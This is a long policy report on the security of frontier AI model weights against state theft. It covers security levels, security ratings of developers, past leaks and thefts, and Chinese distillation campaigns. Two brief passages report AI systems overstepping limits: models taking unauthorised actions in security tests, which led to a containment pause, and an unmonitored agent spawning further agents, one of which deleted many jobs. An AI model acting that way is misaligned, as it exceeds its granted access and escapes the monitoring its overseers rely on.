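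The European Union relies heavily on disclosure. Its AI Act has a code of practice detailing developers' duties, and developers who follow it produce Safety and Security Reports. Williams and Freund judge that these call for broadly the same information as the Risk Reports Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. Such reports help regulators notice a developer with weak security, but they solve the collective action problem only if a regulator then makes that developer spend as much as its more careful rivals.

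A company also gains less from good security than its country does. Nevo gives this, alongside the competition between developers, as a reason to expect the market to underinvest. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead of China, and a theft, with a 20 percent chance each year, would wipe out that lead. The expected loss is 2.4 months a year. A defence that prevented the theft but slowed all their research by 10 percent would lose them 1.2 months a year, so the country would keep more of its lead by adopting it. This example overstates the benefit of the defence, because stolen weights reveal little about how to build the next model. A company that adopted the defence alone would lose some of its lead over its American competitors every month, even though a Chinese theft would not have reduced that lead.

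Yet both leading companies did slow down in 2026 without a rule requiring it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, while staff hardened the research environments and extended their monitoring. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. These pauses were mainly meant to contain the models, and keeping spies out was at most a secondary purpose. They still show that a frontier developer will delay training for weeks when it is worried enough, even if it can't be sure its rivals will do the same.

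### What only a government can supply

Some protections are unavailable to a private firm at any price. In his proposal for IFP, Nevo notes that the US government has kept some anti-tamper technology to itself because it is sensitive. Intelligence agencies hold the best information on which states are trying to steal what, and company staff need security clearances to see it. Screening employees thoroughly may require changes to employment law, and he cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Commercial security testers also can't fully imitate a state's hackers.

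Government help also has limits. Brundage argues that American developers could not require everyone to hold a security clearance, because too many of the people they depend on are not citizens. Nevo proposes a separate screening process that balances security against the speed of hiring. It would probably be riskier than a full clearance, but it would be far better than relying on the records an ordinary employer can check.

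This claim has stronger support than the other three, since RAND reached the same conclusion in 2024 and Anthropic repeated it in 2026.

### Sharing the bill

Brundage thinks shared investment could greatly reduce the costs of protecting weights. A government could give chip makers tax credits to bring confidential computing to market sooner, and could favour chips that have it when awarding contracts. Governments or charities could also pay for open, well-documented software that lets a company's staff query and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Every developer now builds its own version of such software, though many use the same underlying tools. He cites single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services, as an example of good engineering that made office computing both safer and more convenient. Nobody knows how far similar engineering could reduce the cost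 of protecting weights, and he thinks the only way to find out is to run trials and publish the results.

Nevo proposes a much larger effort, a national sprint of two to three years in which the White House would coordinate the defence, commerce and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and which existing sites it could convert. It would then build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them, to test the technology and train staff. Full-scale sites would follow. The government would own them and private partners would help run them, much as they do at the US national laboratories.

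At the same time, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to verify large amounts of software and replace insecure parts of it. The Commerce Department would map the supply chain down to individual components and shipping routes. Four times a year, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with zero-days and break-ins, and would use insider credentials to test the defences against a rogue employee. Those exercises would come closer than anything yet tried to showing whether an SL5 defence works.

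Nevo presents the programme as a way to keep options open. The country would develop the tools and decide later which models need them, so the programme itself would not slow anyone down. This is a good answer to the problems of money and state inputs, but a developer would still lose speed once it moved its researchers into the secure site. The problem of rivals would also remain unless the government required all of them to move, which Nevo mentions as a possibility but does not insist on.

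His schedule also looks optimistic. Two to three years from 2025 is 2027 or 2028, but the SL5 Task Force, which began with the slowest parts of the job, is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the company's weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from model development to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved.

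A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead. By the earlier arithmetic, a firm that slowed its research by 10 percent would take about 14 months to lose as much time. The true loss is smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and expected to recover some, "but far from all", of the delay. Even so, Anthropic gave up a noticeable part of its lead, partly for security, with no rule binding its rivals, although it says it can't take on the highest security alone. Investors seem not to have minded. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a permanent slowdown.

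The delay is evidence against the strongest form of the claim about rivals, that a company can't slow down at all unless the others do. It isn't evidence against the weaker form, that no company could accept the much larger losses SL5 might involve. Six weeks is too short to redesign a chip or put up a shielded building, but long enough for the kind of work Anthropic did in the spring, such as removing access and closing off network connections. That work mostly hinders attackers below the top level.

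Some people doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished training one set of models and was using the gap to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee could expose it. That risk makes an outright lie unlikely, but outsiders still can't tell how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have spent on other work in any case, or how the time was divided between security and alignment.

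Amodei also asked for regulation that would make larger sacrifices feasible. Ortutay reports that he wants the law to block developers from training or releasing models past certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. This partly answers Williams and Freund's call in the spring for a harder push for regulation. In the meantime, Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be good evidence that the company can make larger sacrifices than its written policy commits it to. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will have to guess whether Anthropic went ahead because its defences were ready or because its rivals were too close.

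## Security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and is two levels below SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority state operations. If the rating is roughly right, the shortfall version of the claim is true of two leading developers.

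### Where the rating came from

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the story. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) and other reports repeated the rating within two days, but they add no evidence because they all relied on the same newspaper story.

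Brianna Rosen, one of two former officials who spoke on the record, worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that even SL3 falls well short of what a company needs against a state as capable as China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she recommended isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. Most of these measures are on RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5.

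Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". If they could do a lot more, they have not reached the limit of what they can bear, which counts slightly against the cost version. Her call for a requirement fits the argument about rivals, since a legal requirement would bind them all.

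Anthropic disputed how the story described the reviews. Faisal reports that it said RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But it also accepted that it needs to invest more to counter advanced state threats (Κυανούρας, 2026, *OpenAI και Anthropic*), and it called protecting the strongest models a matter of national security. Its complaint was therefore more about the reviewers' evidence than their conclusion.

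### Ordinary state operations

A company at SL3 is at risk from OC4 operations as well as the rare top-priority operation, because SL3 is not designed to stop either. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so it can go after model weights without giving up other intelligence it badly wants.

If an OC4 operation, which costs up to $10 million, had a 30 percent chance of success against a company at SL3, three independent attempts would have a 66 percent chance of at least one success. Together they would cost at most $30 million, or 3 percent of the budget of one top-priority operation. Weak defences make each attempt more likely to succeed, and cheap enough that a state will probably make more attempts.

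States also had a new reason to try to steal weights. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to the encryption that protects banking and government secrets. Κυανούρας notes that American officials said the danger was neither immediate nor general. Even so, an intelligence agency would value a model that can find weaknesses in other countries' encryption.

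### What Anthropic had already conceded

Anthropic had said much the same about itself in August, in a Risk Report covering February to July 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days, and said that no frontier developer, including itself, currently met the higher standard of protecting against them.

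In a chain of zero-days, an attacker exploits several unknown flaws one after another. One flaw might let the attacker take over an employee's laptop, the next a server that the laptop can reach, and a third the software that restricts who can read the weights.

Anthropic's admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company that sells to security-conscious customers has good reason not to exaggerate its weaknesses. Its statement about other developers deserves less weight, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and its own shortfall looks less bad if they share it.

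The appendix lists ten controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, only approved programs can run, and staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. These rules would have hindered Joshua Schulte, who acted alone when he stole from the CIA. They offer less protection against someone who has taken over the software that enforces them, since that person can forge the second approval.

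Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version, and ai.rud.is points out that readers can't tell which six. Another incident in the Risk Report suggests what such a caveat might cover. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff noticed because of the deletions, which Anthropic thinks were a mistake. A spy copying files would try not to leave such a trace. At the time of the report, monitoring still did not cover every employee or every use of such clusters.

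Anthropic also expects defence to get harder, for three reasons. It is renting computing power from more providers, some with less mature security than others. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. And as Anthropic blocks easier ways of exploiting its models, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

If attackers keep gaining on defenders, the yearly chance of theft will rise, which supports the horizon version. However, the trend affects some defences more than others. Attackers with better hacking tools will find more flaws in ordinary software, but they won't be able to send data any faster through a physically slow cable.

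In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects to leaving states out of scope, writing "No good." He is especially worried about Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in August. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model, and Anthropic said it would use Model 2 only internally. Because an internal model doesn't have to serve millions of customers, Anthropic could protect it much more strongly than its public models.

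### The argument over ASL-3

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite the similar names. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for states. It predicted that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

Under ASL-3, the company must be highly protected against most attempts by attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

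Later in 2025, the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that the company was probably breaking its promise to protect against corporate espionage teams. The post counted teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon among these, and judged that Anthropic probably could not withstand them. These companies run large cloud data centres, and a spy whose employer owns the building and the machines starts with a huge advantage.

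Someone at Anthropic replied that this threat was out of scope, citing the May 2025 revision that excluded sophisticated insiders. The post disputed this. The answer depends on whether a data centre manager at a cloud company is an insider. If Anthropic has authorised that manager to handle the weights, the exclusion might apply. The post assumed that most managers and executives at these companies had no such authorisation, which would make them outsiders like any other corporate spy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, was among those who responded, but the critic was "not quite sure what to make of" his note.

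The critic's reading of "corporate espionage teams" seems better, since the phrase makes no exception for companies that own data centres. But the dispute matters more for how far to trust Anthropic's promises than for the risk of theft by a state, because a state can bribe a cloud company's technician whether or not Anthropic's policy classes that person as an insider.

ASL-3 may also help explain the December rating. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an insider with real access, while ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall just short of SL3, so Anthropic and the reviewers could both be right. The reviewers' reasons are not public, and this may not be why they marked Anthropic down.

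### How far to trust an outside rating

An assessor rates a company by comparing its protections with RAND's list for each level. The levels are cumulative, so one missing measure can keep a company from reaching a level. If a level had 30 measures and a careful company had a 95 percent chance of having finished each one, independently, its chance of having finished all 30 would be only about 21 percent. "Not fully at SL3" could therefore describe a company with one unfinished project or one with ten, and the second would be much easier to steal from.

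The assessor also has to decide which sites count as part of the company. Anthropic and OpenAI run models in many data centres, and a thief needs to copy the weights from only one. If nine sites are at SL3 and one is at SL2, the weights are protected only to SL2.

An assessor without access to a company's systems has to rely on sources such as published policies and interviews. Anthropic's objection implies that the reviewers may have missed protections it keeps secret, which would make their rating too low. But they could also have given credit for controls that have gaps, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every employee, which would make the rating too high. The second mistake is probably more common. The CIA had certified a network of its own that was breached, even though nobody was monitoring what users did on it.

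The main conclusion doesn't depend on a precise rating. Even if the reviewers rated the companies one level too low, the companies would be at SL4, which RAND would not expect to stop a top-priority operation. The conclusion would be wrong only if the reviewers' ratings were about two levels too low and Anthropic's August report was wrong in the same direction.

The published accounts of the reviews give no rating for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The best comparison for Google DeepMind is Nevo's 2025 finding that the company planned only SL2 for some dangerous models, though its defences could be better than its written plan. A state may settle for a model from the developer with the weakest security, so the missing ratings may matter more than the leaked ones for OpenAI and Anthropic.

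### Estimates since 2024

Earlier estimates were mostly worse. The Washington Times reported in June 2024 that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. It described the protection against espionage at some leading laboratories as "pitiful". The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gave a better assessment, placing most developers at SL2 or SL3, and its speaker thought they could solve the problem without new science. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 project, estimated that developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

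Both companies have since taken further security measures. In July 2025, OpenAI was tightening its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI reportedly sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's outputs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter spying by states.

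Taken at face value, Thiergart's estimate and the December rating suggest that the leading companies gained about one level in 19 months. At that pace they would reach SL4 in mid-2028 and SL5 in early 2030, somewhat later than the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. This projection is very rough because the estimates come from different people with different access, and because the gap between SL4 and SL5 is much wider than the one between SL3 and SL4.

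The higher levels also depend more on buildings and hardware, which companies can't change quickly. In April 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described an outside investigation that found that the top AI data centres were vulnerable to model theft, and that the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate sites, probably were also. Co-author Edouard Harris warned that developers could end up with dozens of sites that they couldn't retrofit to the necessary level. If he is right, a developer that builds quickly now may be stuck near SL3 at those sites no matter how much it later spends on software.

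### From "below SL3" to "cannot be secured"

The December rating put the companies near SL3, but the evidence suggests that better security is possible, so the rating does not prove that nobody can secure weights against a state. Neuberger thinks the companies could do a lot more, and Rosen can name the measures. Several protections on RAND's SL4 list, such as hardware that caps output, were already available in 2024. The companies have held back partly because they fear falling behind rivals, as Anthropic's retreat from its promises showed.

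The rating should barely change anyone's view of the impossibility version. Companies would probably be at about SL3 in 2026 if no defence could ever work, and also if SL5 is achievable but the hardware won't be ready until 2028. If someone started with a 20 percent belief in impossibility and put the chance of that rating at 95 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second, the December news should raise that belief to about 21 percent.

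A future rating would be much stronger evidence that theft can't be prevented if the company had installed everything on the SL5 list and expert attackers still got the weights out every time.

### From "vulnerable" to "already stolen"

The reviewers rated only the defences, so their ratings don't show that China already has the weights. To conclude that the weights have been stolen, we would also need good reason to think it nearly certain that a state has launched a serious operation against the developer and that the operation has already succeeded.

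Constantin offers some evidence about attempts, quoting the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed threats, as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider profits from such fears, but the claim is plausible, and the companies' new hires suggest that they believe it. It doesn't show how many attempts were aimed at weights or came close to reaching them.

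RAND allows an OC4 operation about a year, so a state that started from nothing when a model was finished might not get the weights until newer models had replaced it. But a state that broke in two years ago and was never found could take each new model as it appears. The "already stolen" claim is therefore most plausible if the intruders broke in long before the current models were finished. To find out, the companies would have to search years of old logs, and the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring suggest that some of the records they need may never have existed.

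## Thefts and leaks at AI companies so far

The public record includes two leaks of weights and several thefts of other things, but no confirmed case of a state stealing weights from a frontier developer.

### Two models whose weights got out

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. Those it approved could download the weights to their own machines. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan, and anyone could then copy them. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

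In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model.

Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leakers didn't have to break into anything. If 500 people hold a copy and each has a 1 percent chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does so is over 99 percent. Meta can't have regarded LLaMA as a vital secret, because in July 2023 it let almost anyone download the next version. These leaks are therefore very weak evidence about the safety of weights that a developer keeps to itself.

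### OpenAI's messages and Google's chip designs

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times, which reported the breach in July 2024, said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a competent intelligence service would also try to make its hacker look like a private individual.

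In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) counts the breach as a theft of algorithmic secrets, meaning private knowledge of how to design and train models. She was on OpenAI's board when it happened.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023 by uploading them to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. By early 2023 Ding was also running his own AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

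The Justice Department's list of the stolen secrets does not include weights. At 3,000 characters a page, the text of 2,000 pages is about 6 megabytes, which even a 10-kilobyte-per-second link would transfer in ten minutes.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. Prosecutors had argued that Ding meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government, and he had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. Chhabria thought this suggested only "an intent to make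 money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. By October he was appealing, and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Accounts written before August, including Toner's, describe him as convicted of economic espionage, so a reader who relies on them will wrongly count his case as a proven theft on behalf of a state.

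### Contractors and suppliers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of testers access to Claude Mythos Preview, then among its most capable models. A small group in a private online forum began using it on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg story summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also had to guess where to find the model, and Fortune (2026) reports that it used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a training-data supplier.

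Toner told the Senate that the Mercor hackers had taken four terabytes of data. Someone stealing a frontier model's weights would need to move about as much. The Mercor theft shows that the size of a transfer won't by itself stop a thief, though it doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI would fail to notice one that large.

Anthropic's August Risk Report describes what was probably the same misuse of Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and reported that nobody had taken weights or breached its core networks.

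Anthropic could recover quickly only because the contractors had access to the model but no copy of it, and it could end that access by cancelling a key. After the LLaMA leak, Meta could not recall the copies already on strangers' computers.

A state could have used a similar route by getting a spy hired to rate and test answers from Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people could reach the models through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors do this work. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A spy hired this way would still have been several steps from the weights.

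Criminals also broke into Fireworks twice in October 2026. The company runs AI models for other businesses. In the second attack, they reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider they had compromised. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they took datasets and "other AI-related data", which could include weights. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, but frontier developers also rent machines from cloud providers.

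| Incident | What got out | Who took or leaked it | Weights? | State involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Documents on chips and supercomputers | An employee, Linwei Ding | None listed | Not proven |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | The models themselves | An unidentified person | Yes | No public evidence |
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Details of its technology | An unidentified hacker | No | OpenAI believed not |
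| Mistral's "miqu", 2024 | A compressed copy of an old model | A customer's employee | Yes | No public evidence |
| Mercor, 2026 | Four terabytes of data, much of it useful for training | Hackers | None reported | No public evidence |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | Contractors and members of an online forum | No | No public evidence |
| Fireworks, October 2026 | Billing information, datasets and other AI data | Criminals | Unclear | No public evidence |

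These incidents support the shortfall version. None of the incidents in the table required anything like a top-priority operation, and a company that a contractor or a lone engineer can steal from is unlikely to be ready for a state. The support is only moderate because most victims lost things they probably guarded less closely than their weights. But a small theft can make a larger one easier, as the Mercor data apparently helped the forum group find Mythos Preview.

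The incidents offer little support for the cost version of the claim. Anthropic closed the contractors' route the day it learned of it, so the flaw had evidently survived because nobody had noticed it, not because fixing it was too expensive. None of these attackers faced eight independent layers of security or a slow outgoing link, so the table offers almost no evidence about whether such defences would work.

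### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

The strongest public allegations of large-scale copying by Chinese companies concern distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

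American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly went through cloud providers and resellers, including a grey market of relays known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a developer blocked one route, their software switched to another. In the same month, Anthropic said that seven China-based laboratories had run such campaigns against Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). It had named three in February.

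The agencies wrote that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is weaker than saying the government ordered the campaigns, paid for them or received the results, since a government can know what its companies are doing and let them continue. The phrase is some evidence that Beijing approves of getting American capabilities this way, but it doesn't show that distillation is an intelligence operation.

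The advisory also contains at least one apparent error. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but R1 came out in January 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of the companies' strategy is also disputable. Toner thinks distillation helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. In February Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges by three companies, only 150,000 of them by DeepSeek. Yet *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models. However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and the agencies may have secret evidence.

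### Why distillation does not copy weights

A company that wants to distil a model, known as the teacher, into its own model, the student, typically works like this:

1. It sends the teacher a prompt, such as a programming problem. The developer's computers run the prompt through the teacher's weights and send back only the answer.
2. It saves the prompt and answer as a training example, then repeats this thousands or millions of times.
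3. It gives the same prompts to the student, which has its own weights and often a different size and layout.
4. Training software measures how unlikely the student was to produce the teacher's answer, and slightly adjusts the student's weights to make that answer more likely.

The software adjusts the student's weights, θ, to minimise −Σ log P(y | x; θ), where x is a prompt and y is the teacher's answer. The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula, so they affect the student only through the answers.

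Suppose a tiny teacher model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. A student model with a single weight can learn from examples to multiply by 6. It will match the teacher perfectly, but no number of answers could reveal whether the teacher's weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. A language model has vastly more weights, and a student trained on its answers will usually match it only on the kinds of prompts the distiller sent.

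The 16 million answers in the February case were also too little data for a full copy of the model's weights, even if someone knew how to recover weights from answers. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, together they would take up about 64 gigabytes, or 16 gigabytes if compressed to a quarter of that size, compared with a terabyte for the weights.

Distillation therefore improves a company's own model but doesn't give the company the model it copied from. The company still has to do the rest of the training, and it loses access to the original model if the developer manages to block it. Someone who steals the weights keeps the original model and can generate as many answers as their chips allow.

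### What happens when distillation counts as theft

Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that calling distillation theft is good rhetoric but inaccurate. The distiller never enters the developer's systems and can't see inside the model. Copyright fits badly because distillation doesn't copy the developer's code, and American law doesn't treat an AI as the author of its answers. Patents fit badly because distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner has tried to keep secret, and any customer can get a model's ordinary answers.

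The objection he takes most seriously is that someone using thousands of fake accounts can learn more than any honest customer could. A US appeals court once let a company pursue a trade secret claim over the mass scraping of its online insurance quotes. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code, and he thinks the argument would probably fail against distillation under current law.

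He says the case would be different if distillers had obtained full private reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence that they had. In September the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before answering. If the developers had kept those steps private, the trade secret argument is stronger than he supposed, although the distillers would still not have the weights.

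Sokhansanj thinks the false identities and evasion are a better basis for legal action, because they may break the US law against computer hacking. He also warns that if every breach of a company's terms of service counts as theft, the word has no clear limit. Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI did at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, so the broad definition would also count American developers as thieves.

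RAND's 2024 report covers mimicry as well as the theft of weight files, so two people can both cite it on theft and mean different things. If distillation counts as theft and the acts of companies count as acts of states, "states will steal frontier AI" is close to true for any model that the public can use. Even perfect security for the weights wouldn't prevent distillation, because the model would still answer the distiller's prompts.

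Distillation and weight theft also call for different defenses. The agencies recommend countering distillation by looking for suspicious accounts, sharing intelligence between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. None of these would stop a spy from copying a weight file. A politician who responded to reports of the "theft" of American models by funding only better account checks would leave the weights as exposed as before.

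### No confirmed theft of weights by a state

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier developer's weights. Toner's April list of thefts from leading AI firms includes algorithmic secrets, chip designs and training data, but no weights. The distillation advisory accuses companies of collecting models' answers, not their weights. The Financial Times story about weak security at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Faisal recounts it, describes theft of their models as a danger but reports no theft.

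The lack of public reports of states stealing weights is only slightly reassuring. The public knows about LLaMA and "miqu" because the leakers wanted everyone to have them. A state would want to keep its theft secret, and could run a stolen model on a closed network for years. The victim might not disclose the theft either, as OpenAI did not disclose a much smaller loss in 2023.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier developer's weights. If 80 percent of such thefts would still be secret, the lack of a public case should lower that estimate only to about 26 percent. If half would still be secret, the estimate should fall to about 18 percent.

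The continuing distillation is better evidence that the companies doing it don't have the weights. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Moonshot probably did not have the weights of Claude Fable 5, because with them it could have produced that data on its own computers, without a network of disguised accounts. Chinese intelligence might still have a copy that it keeps from commercial companies, since a sudden improvement in their models could expose the theft.

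It is also possible that no state has yet made a top-priority attempt, which would leave the developers' defences untested. If Chinese companies can get much of what they want by buying subscriptions, their government has less reason to use one of its few top-priority operations on stealing weights.

That restraint might not last, because distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, which excludes the unreleased models that Banerjee thought most worth stealing. As developers keep more of their best models to themselves, a state that has been content with distillation will have more reason to steal the weights. The Cipher Brief points out that a thief could also distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones, which would partly make up for having too few chips to run the original.

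## A forum dispute over what "state-proof" means, and the arithmetic of time

People who argue about whether states will steal model weights seldom say over how many years. In an exchange under the forum post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, however, one side gave both a probability and a period. The post, a reaction to OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, considers what to do once AI makes AI research ten times faster.

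### What the two sides claimed

One commenter objected that the post paid too little attention to security. The commenter wrote that, at that speed of research, developers would want "state proof" (SL5) protection for their weights and weren't on track to have it. Another commenter, jbash, who had worked in formal security, replied that fully state-proof security is "not a thing". The SL5 advocate dropped the word "fully" and defined "state proof" to mean that even a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. The advocate thought SL5 roughly matched this, though neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues attach a probability or a period to SL5.

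The two had also pictured different attackers. jbash took "top priority" to mean something that China ranks alongside the survival of the state, and insisted that no measures would give 80 percent protection against such an effort for two years. The advocate meant an OC5 operation, one of China's three highest-priority cyberattacks in a given year. jbash apologised for the misunderstanding and softened the claim, but still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect "a file that's in use" against such an operation for two years.

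The remark that state-proof security is "not a thing" is true if it means that no defence reduces the chance of theft to zero. The advocate could accept that, since the definition already allows a 10 to 20 percent chance of theft. The remark gives some support to the horizon version of the claim and none to the other three.

jbash's claim about a file in use is weaker than the impossibility version, though it sounds similar. The impossibility version puts the chance of theft within two years near 1 for every defence, while jbash denies only that defenders can get it down to 20 percent. A defence that stopped half of all top-priority operations would refute the impossibility version but not jbash's claim. jbash gave few reasons. One was that RAND's list omits many standard spying techniques, which jbash didn't name. Another was that even perfect enforcement of a security policy doesn't help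 if the policy has gaps. Both worries are fair, but they apply much more to a public chatbot than to a model that a few hundred people use through a slow link.

jbash then added a version of the cost claim. Nobody would adopt RAND's measures, because isolating the network and controlling the supply chain were both non-starters. jbash had often told people what their security goals required, only for them to refuse, install something "deeply inadequate" and treat it as equivalent. In a later comment, jbash wrote that the necessary security, "if it's possible", would basically shut a developer down and hand its place to a less careful rival. Anthropic has since built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, so "never" may prove too strong, but no developer is known to have adopted the full list.

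jbash preferred to plan for the aftermath of a theft but doubted that developers would do even that, since they would have to accept that their protections would probably fail. Anthropic came fairly close to accepting it in August 2026, when it wrote that its defences weren't designed to stop sophisticated state attackers.

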